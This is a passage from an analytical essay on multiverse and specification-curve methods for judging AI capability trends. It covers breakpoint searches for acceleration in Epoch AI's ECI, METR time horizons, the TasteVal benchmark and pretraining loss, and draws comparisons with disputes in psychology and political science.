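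That last reply is reasonable, but it shows how much of the forecast comes from assumptions about the curve. The argument about infinite horizons is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish whether acceleration starts at a horizon of ten hours or ten years, and the forecast dates depend on this. The forecasters make a stronger case when they say that people have to plan for AI anyway, and that an explicit model is better than an unstated guess. With an explicit model, a reader can at least change *d* and see how the forecast changes.

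### Separate results for rates and dates

A multiverse should report past rates and future dates as separate outcomes, because different choices affect them. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, for example, counting failed human attempts hardly changed the doubling time, but it lengthened the horizons, which would make a projected date earlier. Unlike most measurement choices, the choice of curve changes the average past rate very little but can change a date by decades.

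Doubling time is a poor measure of the past rate in such a multiverse because it is constant only for an exponential. The number of doublings between two fixed dates works for every curve. In the invented example, the three curves double 7.9, 8 and 8 times in the first four years, and 3.3, 8 and 10.4 times in the next four. A single specification curve could reasonably show the first set, but a median of the second would mean little.

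Dates need more care because some curves never reach the threshold. Dropping those specifications would bias the result towards early dates, so the analyst should report how many there are. Averaging the remaining dates is also misleading, because the result depends on how many curves of each type the analyst thought to try, which doesn't measure how likely each type is. With one exponential and two accelerating curves, for example, the median date comes from an accelerating curve, and adding two S-curves would change that without any new data.

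In Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, the shape of the curve is an uncertain choice, so each shape should have its own multiverse of dates. Within each multiverse, the analyst can vary the tasks, AI models and period as before. The analyst should set the threshold as close to the data as the question allows, state its units, and report the assumed curve next to every date.

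## Testing for acceleration across many analyses

A multiverse analysis is more useful for testing whether AI progress has already sped up, which is a question about existing data, than for forecasting whether it will. However, the estimated size of the speed-up depends heavily on choices that few readers would notice.

### One breakpoint, six speed-ups

Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the ECI record using a single specification. It also found a 40% speed-up starting in October 2024 in METR's time horizons.

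A fit of this type bends once but doesn't jump:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c*·max(0, *t* − τ)

Here τ is the breakpoint, *b* is the slope before it and *b* + *c* is the slope after it, so the speed-up is (*b* + *c*)/*b*.

The table below shows refits of Epoch AI's published scores that vary two choices. The first choice is whether the series of records starts with Gopher (December 2021), GPT-3.5 (March 2022) or GPT-4 (March 2023). The series always ends with Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). The second choice is whether the two lines must meet at the break, as in the formula, or can be separate, which allows a sudden jump. In each row, a least-squares search picks the break date, with at least three AI models on each side.

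| Records since | AI models | Lines | Best break | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | 17 | joined | Apr 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 times |
| Dec 2021 | 17 | separate | between Mar 2023 and Feb 2024 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 1.1 times |
| Mar 2022 | 14 | joined | Mar 2024 | 4.1 | 15.9 | 3.9 times |
| Mar 2022 | 14 | separate | May 2024 | 3.9 | 14.0 | 3.6 times |
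| Mar 2023 | 13 | joined | Apr 2024 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.0 times |
| Mar 2023 | 13 | separate | May 2024 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 8.5 times |

The first row nearly reproduces Epoch AI's result, so Epoch AI probably used a similar method. The speed-up in the other rows ranges from almost none to more than eightfold.

All six estimates of the recent pace fall between 14 and 16 points a year, but the estimates of the earlier pace differ. Because the speed-up is the recent pace divided by the earlier one, a difference of a few points a year in the earlier pace changes it greatly. Reporting the two slopes would be more informative than reporting their ratio.

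None of the three starting dates is clearly right. A series that starts with GPT-4 begins just after a big advance and then covers a year in which the record hardly moved, which makes the early pace look slow. Starting in 2021 avoids this but relies on some very uncertain scores. The record rises 15 points between December 2021 and March 2022, nearly as much as in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, but the intervals around those scores are 18 to 33 points wide. In the second row, a pause after GPT-4, with roughly the same pace before and after it, describes the data best.

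### Epoch AI's April 2026 study

The closest thing to a multiverse analysis of AI trends is a study Epoch AI published in April 2026. It fits eight curves to four measures of capability, with the data prepared in four ways, for 128 combinations. The measures are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark.

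For each measure, Epoch AI prepared the data in these ways:

- only the AI models that beat every earlier one when they came out
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- the same daily series, with a sloping line between records instead of steps

The last version prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

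The eight curves include a straight line, a line with at most one breakpoint, and a "reasoning split" that fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five are a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Epoch AI constrained these five so that they could speed up but not slow down. The study therefore mostly compares steady growth with various kinds of acceleration.

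Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates forecasting. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main test was the average error over the following six months, a horizon Epoch AI chose in advance. For the two data preparations that use individual releases, it calculated the errors both per release and per day. This produced six rankings for each measure, or 24 in total.

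Small differences in error can be due to chance, so Epoch AI also repeated each ranking with one observation, or a block of 10% of the days, left out. A curve counts as "best-performing" if it beats the overall winner in at least 5% of these repetitions. In a series of 20 AI models or fewer, each omission is at least 5% of the total, so a curve qualifies if leaving out just one model puts it ahead of the winner. Epoch AI calls the rule approximate. It shows how much a ranking depends on individual AI models, but not how the ranking would change with a different history of releases.

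Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI says its main conclusions hold for all four ways of preparing the data. On those three measures, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. In that fit, reasoning models start with a jump and then improve two to three times as fast as non-reasoning ones. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the study can't give a precise growth rate.

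On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark rewards different skills, because AI models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an analysis of it could easily miss a real acceleration.

Three measures out of four is weaker support than it sounds, because the three cover many of the same AI models and the ECI includes several of the benchmarks in the mathematics index. All three also lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have focused their reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

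### What the study left fixed

The study took each measure as given. It didn't cross the eight curves with different sets of benchmarks, different success curves for the time horizon or different human task times. It also didn't vary the starting year, which makes a large difference in the table above. It weighted every score equally, although the early ECI scores are much less certain than the recent ones. Nobody can draw a specification curve from its results, because it reports which curves predict best rather than a speed-up for every combination.

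Epoch AI had already linked the speed-up to reasoning models in its December 2025 analysis, so it knew the pattern when it chose the reasoning split. Cross-validation penalises a curve for fitting noise in the training data, but it can't correct for choosing a curve that the full dataset suggested. The split also uses more information than the other curves, because it predicts a future release from whether it is a reasoning model as well as from its date, while the others use only the date. For the ECI, the shortest training period ends in June 2024, before any reasoning model had come out, so it contains no data for fitting the second line.

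New AI models provide a fairer test. Two have set ECI records since the study, according to scores Epoch AI published by September 2026. The table compares their scores with two straight lines fitted to the records up to March 2026.

| AI model | Release date | Actual score | Predicted from reasoning records | Predicted from all records since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.4 | 158.5 |
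| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 161.1 | 160.2 |

The reasoning line was closer both times, but only by about a point, and each score's 90% interval is about six points wide. Both lines predicted scores that were too low. Epoch AI recalculated the older scores along with the new ones, so these aren't quite real forecasts.

The same scores cast some doubt on whether reasoning explains all of the acceleration. The highest score by a non-reasoning model rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, but by 11 points over the following year. Progress among non-reasoning models therefore also sped up, starting before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that several related changes happened within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, and that its split can't separate them.

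### Why searching for a break misleads

Using a program to search for the best breakpoint has the same problem as picking one by eye from a plot. Even when growth is steady, random errors make some stretches look slow and others fast, and the search finds the date that best separates them.

Ho and colleagues measured this problem in their own method. They simulated AI models and benchmarks, estimated capabilities from the simulated scores, searched for the best breakpoint, and raised an alarm if the slope after it was more than a set multiple of the slope before. When the simulated capabilities began improving twice as fast, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. On real data, they found a 1.95-fold speed-up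 from April 2024, just below their threshold of two.

The 38% comes from simulations of many situations, including some with little data after the break, where slopes are especially uncertain. It therefore isn't the probability that the 2024 acceleration is a fluke. Estimating that probability would require simulations with the real release dates and a realistic amount of noise.

Researchers can test whether an apparent acceleration could be due to chance by running the same search on random data with a steady growth trend and counting how often it finds a change as large as the one in the real data.

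### TasteVal's trend test

A good example comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested proposes experiments, and a second model, the same in every run, codes and runs them. The main score, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best human expert needs to reach a result divided by the computing time the AI model needs to reach the same result. An AI model that needs half as much has a multiplier of two.

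Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends to 17 AI models that were at the frontier when released. At every possible break date that left at least three models on each side, they compared two separate lines with a single line, using the statistic

*F* = [(*R*₁ − *R*₂)/2] / [*R*₂/(*n* − 4)]

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the sums of squared errors for one line and two lines, and *n* is the number of AI models. A large *F* means that the second line reduces the errors by more than its two extra parameters would be expected to.

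The highest *F* was 26.5, for a break on 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. To test whether the search could produce a peak that high by chance, they created 3,000 artificial series by adding reshuffled errors to the single line, and repeated the search on each. Fewer than 0.1% had a peak that high. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it.

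They ran the same search on a second score from the same runs, the performance multiplier, which compares final results and ignores how much computing time they took. Its highest *F* was 7.2, again on 11 December. If someone had chosen that date in advance and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the p-value would be

*p* = (1 + 2*F*/(*n* − 4))^(−(*n* − 4)/2) = (1 + 14.4/13)^(−6.5) ≈ 0.008

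Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend, with a doubling time of 14.6 months, because the test that included the search gave a p-value of 0.12. The earlier result looks like strong evidence of a change, but it did not account for the search.

The two scores differ partly because they scale progress differently. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose from 0.70 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30. The claim that research taste is accelerating therefore depends on whether the reader cares about better results or saving computing time.

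Jaffe and Sherburn searched for the break again in each of the 1,000 bootstrap samples they used for the doubling time's interval. It fell on the same date in only 48% of them. Allowing the date to move widened the interval for the recent doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months. The median stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in sensitivity checks, though each check changed only one thing.

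### A joint test for acceleration

TasteVal's correction covers the search for a date within one specification. A multiverse needs to account for the other choices as well. The joint test from the hurricane study can be adapted to do this:

1. Estimate a steady growth rate from the real data, along with the size and pattern of the errors around it.
2. Keep every AI model's real release date and generate artificial scores that grow at that steady rate, with random errors added. Include AI models that didn't set records.
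3. Run every specification on the artificial scores. Where a specification uses only records, select them again, and where it searches for a break, repeat the search.
4. Write down the median speed-up across all the specifications.
5. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The joint p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose median speed-up is at least as large as the real one.

It is better to define the speed-up as the slope after the break minus the slope before it than as the ratio of the two. The ratio becomes very large or negative when the earlier slope is close to zero, which will happen in some simulations. In the six refits above, the difference ranges from 1.4 to 13.5 points a year, with a median of about 11.

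The test should also use the speed-up itself rather than *F*. The second row of that table has a fairly high *F* of about 11 because a single straight line doesn't fit the pause after GPT-4. A test based on *F* would reject steady growth in that row, even though the pace hardly differs before and after the pause.

Step 2 involves the hardest decisions. The simplest version gives every AI model an independent error of the same typical size, but real errors differ in size and depend on one another. Epoch AI's scores for early AI models are less certain than those for recent ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 appear to have no error because they define the scale. AI models from one developer often share training methods or even a base model, as o3 and o3-pro do. If the errors of neighbouring AI models have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, 18 models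 provide only about as much information about an average as six independent ones.

Progress may also be uneven. An unusually good AI model raises the starting point for its successors, so later records build on the higher level instead of returning to the earlier trend line. Suppose the record gains 11 points a year on average, and each year's gain varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even with no change in the underlying process, the average gain would be at least 7 points a year higher in the second half of a four-year period than in the first about 8% of the time. The first row of the table shows a difference of that size. Searching for the split date with the largest acceleration would raise this probability further.

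An analyst should therefore run the joint test twice, once with independent errors and once with lasting ones. If only the first version rejects steady growth, the analyst can't use the data to tell a change of pace from a run of good years. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published either version for an AI capability trend.

### The ECI in 2026

The scores up to summer 2026 strengthen the evidence for a change in 2024. With separate lines and a series that starts with GPT-4, the best break is now 12 September 2024, the release date of OpenAI's o1-mini. *F* is about 53, and the fixed-date p-value is only a few in a million even after multiplying it by 13, a cautious correction for searching 13 possible dates. But this calculation assumes independent errors and uses the starting point that makes the early pace look slowest.

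There is much less evidence of another speed-up within the reasoning era. Among the 13 reasoning records up to June 2026, the best-fitting break comes after GPT-5, when the trend rises from 14 to 18 points a year. The p-value is 0.06 if the break date is treated as fixed, but about 0.5 after multiplying by the eight possible dates.

The choice of AI models changes this picture. When nostalgebraist split the record by laboratory, the best scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5. nostalgebraist argues that both laboratories sped up once, by a factor of about two, and that Anthropic may have done so later because it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. The overall record would then show one company's speed-up followed by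 another's, which could happen without AI models accelerating their own development. That reading is plausible, but September 2025 was chosen as the dividing date after the scores were known, so it needs the same correction as any other break.

Later scores can test the overall trend without a search. The line through the 13 reasoning records reaches about 169 points when extended to 6 December 2026, and a new record on that date should fall within about 3 points of that value. A score above that range would suggest that the pace had increased again, though one AI model's score wouldn't be enough to tell a faster trend from a one-off jump.

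### The sevenfold speed-up in pretraining loss

The largest claimed acceleration comes from the smallest of these series. Cotra and colleagues fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's models. On these lines, the loss falls by about 0.12 between the break in February 2026 and November, more than it does from GPT-3.5 to the break.

So something clearly changed, but the estimate of a sevenfold speed-up depends on an earlier slope that is close to zero. If the recent slope stays at 0.156 a year, raising the earlier slope from 0.016 to 0.039 would reduce the speed-up from tenfold to fourfold, which spans METR's entire published range.

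The earlier slope depends on which AI models are included in the fit. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but that GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. In a fit to all the models, GPT-4.5 is one good result among many mediocre ones. A fit to only the record-setting models would drop most of the mediocre results, which would probably make the earlier slope steeper and the speed-up smaller.

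Mowshowitz also mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that divide text into the units a language model predicts. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for that. If the new units are longer, each is harder to predict, so newer AI models would look worse than they are. An uncorrected switch in 2024 would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the later speed-up, although it couldn't explain a fall among AI models that all use the new tokenizer. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test data, taken from its own code, are limited.

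The most serious alternative explanation is that delayed progress arrived all at once. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. If so, the delay made the earlier slope too low and the later one too high. The total fall, spread evenly from GPT-3.5 to November 2026, is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one.

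The joint test has to allow for uneven progress like this. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a lasting acceleration would continue. Nine months of data can't distinguish these cases, and two joined lines can't represent a one-off catch-up because the second line continues at the new pace.

METR researchers have proposed that AI models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, which could explain why the ECI and METR's own index show no matching break. Techkoll reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research reports.

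Data from a second laboratory would be more useful than further fits to the same 13 points. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026. If OpenAI was mainly catching up after its own problems, there is no reason to expect Anthropic's curve to bend in February 2026 as well.

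## What the spread of results can and cannot show

An analyst could easily refit OpenAI's 13 loss figures in several hundred ways and plot the resulting speed-ups. It would usually be a mistake to read the spread of those speed-ups as a margin of error.

### Criticism, persuasion and inference

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman distinguish three uses of a multiverse in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* and trust the third much less than the other two.

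Researchers can use a multiverse to criticise a study by showing that other reasonable analysis choices could have led to a different result. Gelman and his co-authors did this with the menstrual-cycle surveys. They weren't trying to find the best estimate of how fertility affects voting, which would have required better measurements.

Researchers can also use a specification curve to persuade readers, but only if nearly all the results agree and readers accept the list of specifications. In 2017, Rohrer used one to argue that birth order hardly affects personality. For almost all the traits in the study, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference. But researchers can quietly leave out a multiverse analysis that doesn't support their conclusion, as they can with any robustness check.

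The third use is inference, where researchers don't know how best to analyse the data and hope that running every analysis will give them the answer. Rohrer and colleagues doubt this for several reasons. People disagree about which specifications belong on the list, and the specifications often answer different questions. It isn't always clear what a joint p-value tests. Hundreds of analyses look impressive, but each may have its own fault, and a reader can't criticise them one by one. Rohrer and colleagues compare the multiverse to the textbook formula for a poll's standard error, which is a useful baseline if nobody takes it too seriously, since it ignores problems such as people who don't respond.

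Most published work on AI trends uses the spread of results for criticism or persuasion. titotal's six curves and Moss's four trajectories criticize forecasts, and Barry's note on Claude Opus 4.6, published by METR, criticizes METR's own estimates. The sensitivity checks by Kwa and colleagues are mainly persuasion, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supported the same doubling time. Epoch AI's April 2026 study comes closest to inference, because it uses 128 combinations to decide whether progress has accelerated. The doubts about inference therefore matter most for claims of acceleration.

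### The illusion of probability

The share of specifications that show an acceleration depends on which specifications were included, and adding more can change it without any new evidence. A share of 80% therefore does not mean there is an 80% chance that progress accelerated, though it is natural to read it that way. Hall, Liu and colleagues (2021) call this misreading the illusion of probability in *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports*.

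The eight doubling times in the earlier worked example show how easily this happens. All four from SWE-bench Verified are under 100 days, and all four from METR's own tasks are over. If an analyst added near-copies of one set of tasks, each leaving out a single unimportant task, the doubling times would barely change.

| Versions of SWE-bench Verified | Versions of METR's tasks | Specifications | Share under 100 days | Median doubling time |
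|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 50% | 93 days |
| 3 | 1 | 16 | 75% | 74 days |
| 9 | 1 | 40 | 90% | 74 days |
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 25% | 113 days |

An analyst who tries five rules for outliers but only two sets of tasks can unintentionally include near-copies of the same analysis, since the outlier rules may all give much the same answer.

Hall and colleagues suggest instead treating every result as possible, even if only one justified specification produces it. This avoids the illusion but lets a single bad specification seriously distort the conclusions. Cantone and Tomaselli (2023), in *Theory and methods of the multiverse*, studied COVID-19 vaccination programmes and deaths among infected people. Most of their results showed fewer deaths with vaccination, but some fairly reasonable choices made vaccination appear to increase deaths, which they consider most likely wrong. A reader who strictly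 followed Hall and colleagues' rule would have to either count that result as possible or find a reason to exclude the specifications that produced it.

### A dozen AI models, reused many times

Specifications are added in blocks, as Cantone and Tomaselli point out, so their results aren't independent in the way that 700 people's answers to a poll more or less are. Adding a three-way choice to a multiverse of four specifications produces twelve, and each new one differs from an existing one in a single respect. The specifications also all use the same data.

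For AI trends, it is possible to work out roughly how much two specifications overlap. Assume that each AI model's score has an independent error of the same size. A trend fitted to all the AI models and one fitted to only some of them then have slopes with a correlation of

√(*S*ₛₒₘₑ / *S*ₐₗₗ)

where *S* is the sum of squared distances between the release dates and their average. For twelve AI models released at even intervals, leaving out one from the middle gives a correlation of 0.999. Leaving out the newest gives 0.88, and leaving out the oldest three gives 0.65. Most robustness checks therefore repeat a large part of the original error.

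If *m* specifications have equally large errors and an average correlation of *r*, their mean is about as precise as the mean of

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With *r* = 0.8, 729 specifications are worth 1.25 independent ones. A million specifications would still be worth only 1.25.

That calculation covers random errors, but a flaw that every specification shares doesn't shrink at all. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI's time horizon doubles every six months on software tasks that a computer can score, but every twelve months on ordinary office work. Every specification in a multiverse built on the software tasks might give a doubling time between five and seven months. The result would look robust, but as an estimate for office work it would be wrong by a factor of about two. Auspurg and Brüderl's lecture slides, *Theory-Guided Research*, make the same point about regressions.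 Running many of them checks robustness "inside" the chosen set of control variables, so it can't reveal a variable that nobody included.

Cantone and Tomaselli argue that a large multiverse built without strong assumptions may be more reliable than a small, carefully tailored one, because biases from independent sources should largely cancel out. This would require the biases to point in different directions. For AI trends, many probably point the same way, because most benchmarks favour work that is easy to score.

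### Screen time: same data, opposite conclusions

In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published a specification curve analysis of whether digital technology harms teenagers' well-being, which Orben also describes in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis. The analysis covered 355,358 people in three large surveys and found a negative association that explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Orben concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify changing policy.

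In 2022, Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues ran their own specification curve analysis on the same surveys. According to Rohrer and colleagues, Twenge's team doubted some of the earlier decisions and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media.

Both groups had used a method meant to remove the analyst's preferences from the result, but one had studied digital technology use among teenagers and the other social media use among girls. A 2020 article, *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, had already objected that several studies with small effects counted television, whose link with well-being is weaker. It also objected to control variables such as physical activity. If screen time makes teenagers unhappy partly by replacing exercise, controlling for exercise removes part of the effect.

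They also disagreed about what counts as small. In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) responded to another paper by Orben and Przybylski and objected to relying on linear correlations. In a simple graph of the data, heavy users of social media were twice as likely to be depressed as light users. A doubled risk can correspond to a tiny share of the variation. If one teenager in ten is a heavy user, and 10% of heavy users are depressed compared with 5% of the others, heavy use explains about 0.4% of the variation in depression.

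Neither curve could show which comparison matters, and the argument continued into 2025, when Jonathan Haidt's website listed a new critique of three later studies co-written by Przybylski. People who disagree about AI progress could easily end up in the same position. Someone interested in programming jobs should choose different benchmarks from someone interested in the whole economy, and each could produce a large, consistent multiverse.

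### Billions of regressions and one letter

A more recent dispute is about mixing such questions in one multiverse. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, examined what makes welfare states more generous, along with three other topics. For welfare states, they formed all 262,143 combinations of control variables from 18 possible causes. They crossed these with seven groups of countries, three periods, six measures of generosity, four ways of allowing for fixed differences and three types of standard error. This produced 396,360,216 regressions.

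For most of the 18 causes, only 20% to 40% of the estimates were significant, and almost all had many estimates in both directions. The choice of countries, period and outcome measure mattered much more than that of control variables. The results for trust in institutions, one of the other topics, were considerably more stable, so the method doesn't make every result look fragile.

The sociologist Katrin Auspurg replied in a letter that mechanically crossing specifications had led to a severe overestimate of uncertainty, according to a summary from her own institute (Quantitative Social Research, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg*, 2025). Rohrer and colleagues report that once she fixed one clear estimand, many of the regressions were no longer justified, and that those regressions had produced much of the variation.

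Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answered that researchers disagree about which choices are justified. Researchers use different indices to measure democracy, for example, and have no agreed list of countries for testing a theory about welfare. Ganslmeier and Vlandas also pointed out that even in Auspurg's restricted set, more than 65% of the estimates of how union membership affects social spending were not significant.

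That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If each study has a 35% chance of detecting a real effect, about 65% of studies will miss it. An insignificant estimate also doesn't contradict a significant one in the same direction. But Ganslmeier and Vlandas are right that narrowing the list can hide disagreement, especially if the person narrowing it already knows the results. Auspurg has the better argument about what the spread means. Welfare spending in Western Europe since 2000 may have different causes from welfare spending across 33 countries since 1980, in which case we shouldn't expect good analyses of the two to agree.

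A multiverse of AI accelerations that mixes metrics in this way could combine the speed-ups reported earlier: none for WeirdML, 1.4 times for METR's time horizons, 1.9 times for the ECI, about 4.7 times for TasteVal's compute multiplier and seven times for OpenAI's pretraining loss. Their median is 1.9, but adding a second fit to the loss data that also gave about seven would raise it to 3.3. Neither median is meaningful, because the five measures cover different abilities and their breaks fall anywhere from April 2024 to February 2026.

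The same mixture would be fair in a critique. If a newspaper reports that "AI progress has doubled in speed", a critic can usefully show that other metrics would have produced a headline figure of 40% or 600%. Rohrer and colleagues also allow this, because researchers can vary which question they ask.

### The same choices in 211 samples

A specification curve also shows which choices matter in one dataset, but not whether the same choices matter in another. Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, using ten large psychology replication projects in which many laboratories had run the same experiment with the same instructions. The projects covered 211 samples of participants and 14 outcomes. The researchers varied only how they prepared the data, for instance which participants they excluded and how they combined several questions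 into one score. This often gave thousands of results per laboratory, and in one project more than half a million.

Within a laboratory, the results typically had a standard deviation of about 0.1 (where 1 is the standard deviation between participants). In the most extreme case, the estimate moved by 1.27, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. Larger samples didn't have noticeably smaller spreads.

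The choices responsible for the spread differed between laboratories. In a project on willpower, the rule for excluding inaccurate participants affected the results most in one laboratory and the rule for outliers in another, although both followed the same protocol. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues conclude that a multiverse analysis of one study may not replicate in new data. Much of the apparent effect of a choice comes from chance, because excluding a few people changes whose random errors affect the result.

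When the team combined laboratories, picking a random specification for each, the standard deviation fell to between 0.02 and 0.04, because random effects of analysis choices mostly cancel out over many samples. The effects of deliberate selection don't cancel out, and in one project, picking the most significant result in each laboratory changed the average effect from −0.03 to 0.45. But about 70% of the multiverses contained no significant result in the predicted direction, so an analyst can't always find the desired answer by trying enough specifications.

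METR's data show the same kind of inconsistency between AI models. Using only private tasks changed the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 far more than those of other models, mainly because of five tasks. This choice may not matter most for next year's models. The comparison has limits, because the Tilburg team chose decisions that it expected to have no systematic effect, and most of the experiments had found little or nothing. Starting an AI trend in 2024 instead of 2019 probably has a systematic effect. But AI has only one history, so nobody can average out the accidental effects over 20 laboratories.

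### Fixing the list in advance

Olsson-Collentine and colleagues advise researchers to preregister the one analysis they think best and to report a multiverse beside it. In the replication projects, the preregistered results were usually near the middle of the range. This may be partly because large teams, including people who expected opposite results, had agreed on the plans.

It is too late to preregister an analysis of AI trends from 2019 to 2026, but analysts can publish their specifications and code now and run them on the AI models released in 2027. Release dates are public, so anyone could check that the plan was published before the models were released.

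A plan written in advance might become outdated. METR's earlier tasks became too short to measure the strongest AI models in 2026, so a plan written a year before would have needed changing just when the results were most interesting. It would help to include a rule for what happens when a benchmark becomes too easy. Committing early to a list of specifications also doesn't ensure that the list is good.

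### Separating the questions

Giving each estimand its own curve answers most of Auspurg's objection, but it can leave readers with many curves to compare. Three uncertain decisions with two options each require eight. Deciding what counts as one question can also be hard. *Visualizing vastness*, an article on plotting multiverses, gives the effect of gender on wages as an example of a general target, but this could mean either the pay gap between all men and all women or the gap between men and women in the same job, which are different quantities.

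*How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) proposes a "robustness radius", which measures how much the estimands of the robustness checks differ from that of the main analysis, instead of assuming they are the same. The measure allows for sampling error and for the overlap between regressions. This is close to what is needed for studying AI trends, but with only a dozen AI models, such a measure would probably be too imprecise to rule out large differences.

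### Weighting by accuracy

It seems sensible to give more weight to specifications that predict better. Ganslmeier and Vlandas kept only the best-fitting 10% of their regressions, and separately weighted all the estimates by fit, and their conclusions hardly changed. Auspurg's institute calls selecting by fit misleading, and she and Brüderl describe averaging over regressions as "not helpful" in their slides.

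A model can predict well and still give a biased estimate of the effect being studied. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation, fatigue helps to predict depression, but controlling for it hides the effect of inflammation. Weighting specifications by predictive accuracy would therefore favour the biased estimates.

For AI trends, predictive accuracy can help choose between curves fitted to the same data. It can't help choose between METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, or between starting in 2019 and starting in 2024, because scores for predicting different data aren't comparable. Even among curves fitted to the same data, the weights can favor one curve far more than the evidence justifies. A common formula makes each weight proportional to e raised to the fit's total log score. A curve that leads by three points then gets 20 times the weight of the other, although a few unusual AI models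 could easily produce that lead. Curves that predict the existing data equally well can also give forecast dates that are years apart, as in the cross-validation results for time horizons.

### Showing both kinds of uncertainty

A plot of estimates without error bars leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having so few AI models. One way to include it is a ratio proposed by Young and Holsteen, which *Stress contagion in school* uses to summarise 9,240 specifications:

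robustness ratio = mean estimate / √(σ²ₛ + σ²ₘ)

σₛ is the average standard error, and σₘ is the standard deviation of the estimates across specifications. As a rule of thumb, a result counts as robust if the ratio is above 2.

In the worked example with six AI models, the horizon on METR's tasks doubled 2.4 times a year in the fit to all six and 3.4 times a year in the fit that starts in 2024. The standard errors average 0.51 and the standard deviation between the two fits is 0.53, so the ratio of the average estimate to the combined uncertainty is 2.9/0.74, or about 3.9. This shows only that the horizon grew, which nobody disputes. The ratio also counts some of the uncertainty twice, because part of the difference between the fits is chance. Random errors alone would typically make the two estimates differ by about 0.6 doublings a year, and they differ by 1.1.

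Keeping the two kinds of uncertainty apart is more informative. Rohrer and colleagues mention a tool called Milliways that does this by plotting the range of probabilities that different specifications give to the same statement. For example, if the error bars are read as rough probabilities, the probability that the doubling time was under 120 days is 15% in the fit to all six AI models and 77% in the fit that starts in 2024. Averaging these to 46% would treat the two starting dates as equally good, which is a judgement about the question that cannot be made from the data.

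## Letting many analysts, human or AI, make the choices

A multiverse can contain only the choices its author thinks of. For instance, the list in the worked example with six AI models left out the exact rule for what counts as a record, a choice that changed one doubling time by 20 days. To find such choices, researchers can give many analysts the same dataset and question and let each decide how to answer it. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) describes how to run such a study.

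### Three studies with human teams

In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. According to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds).

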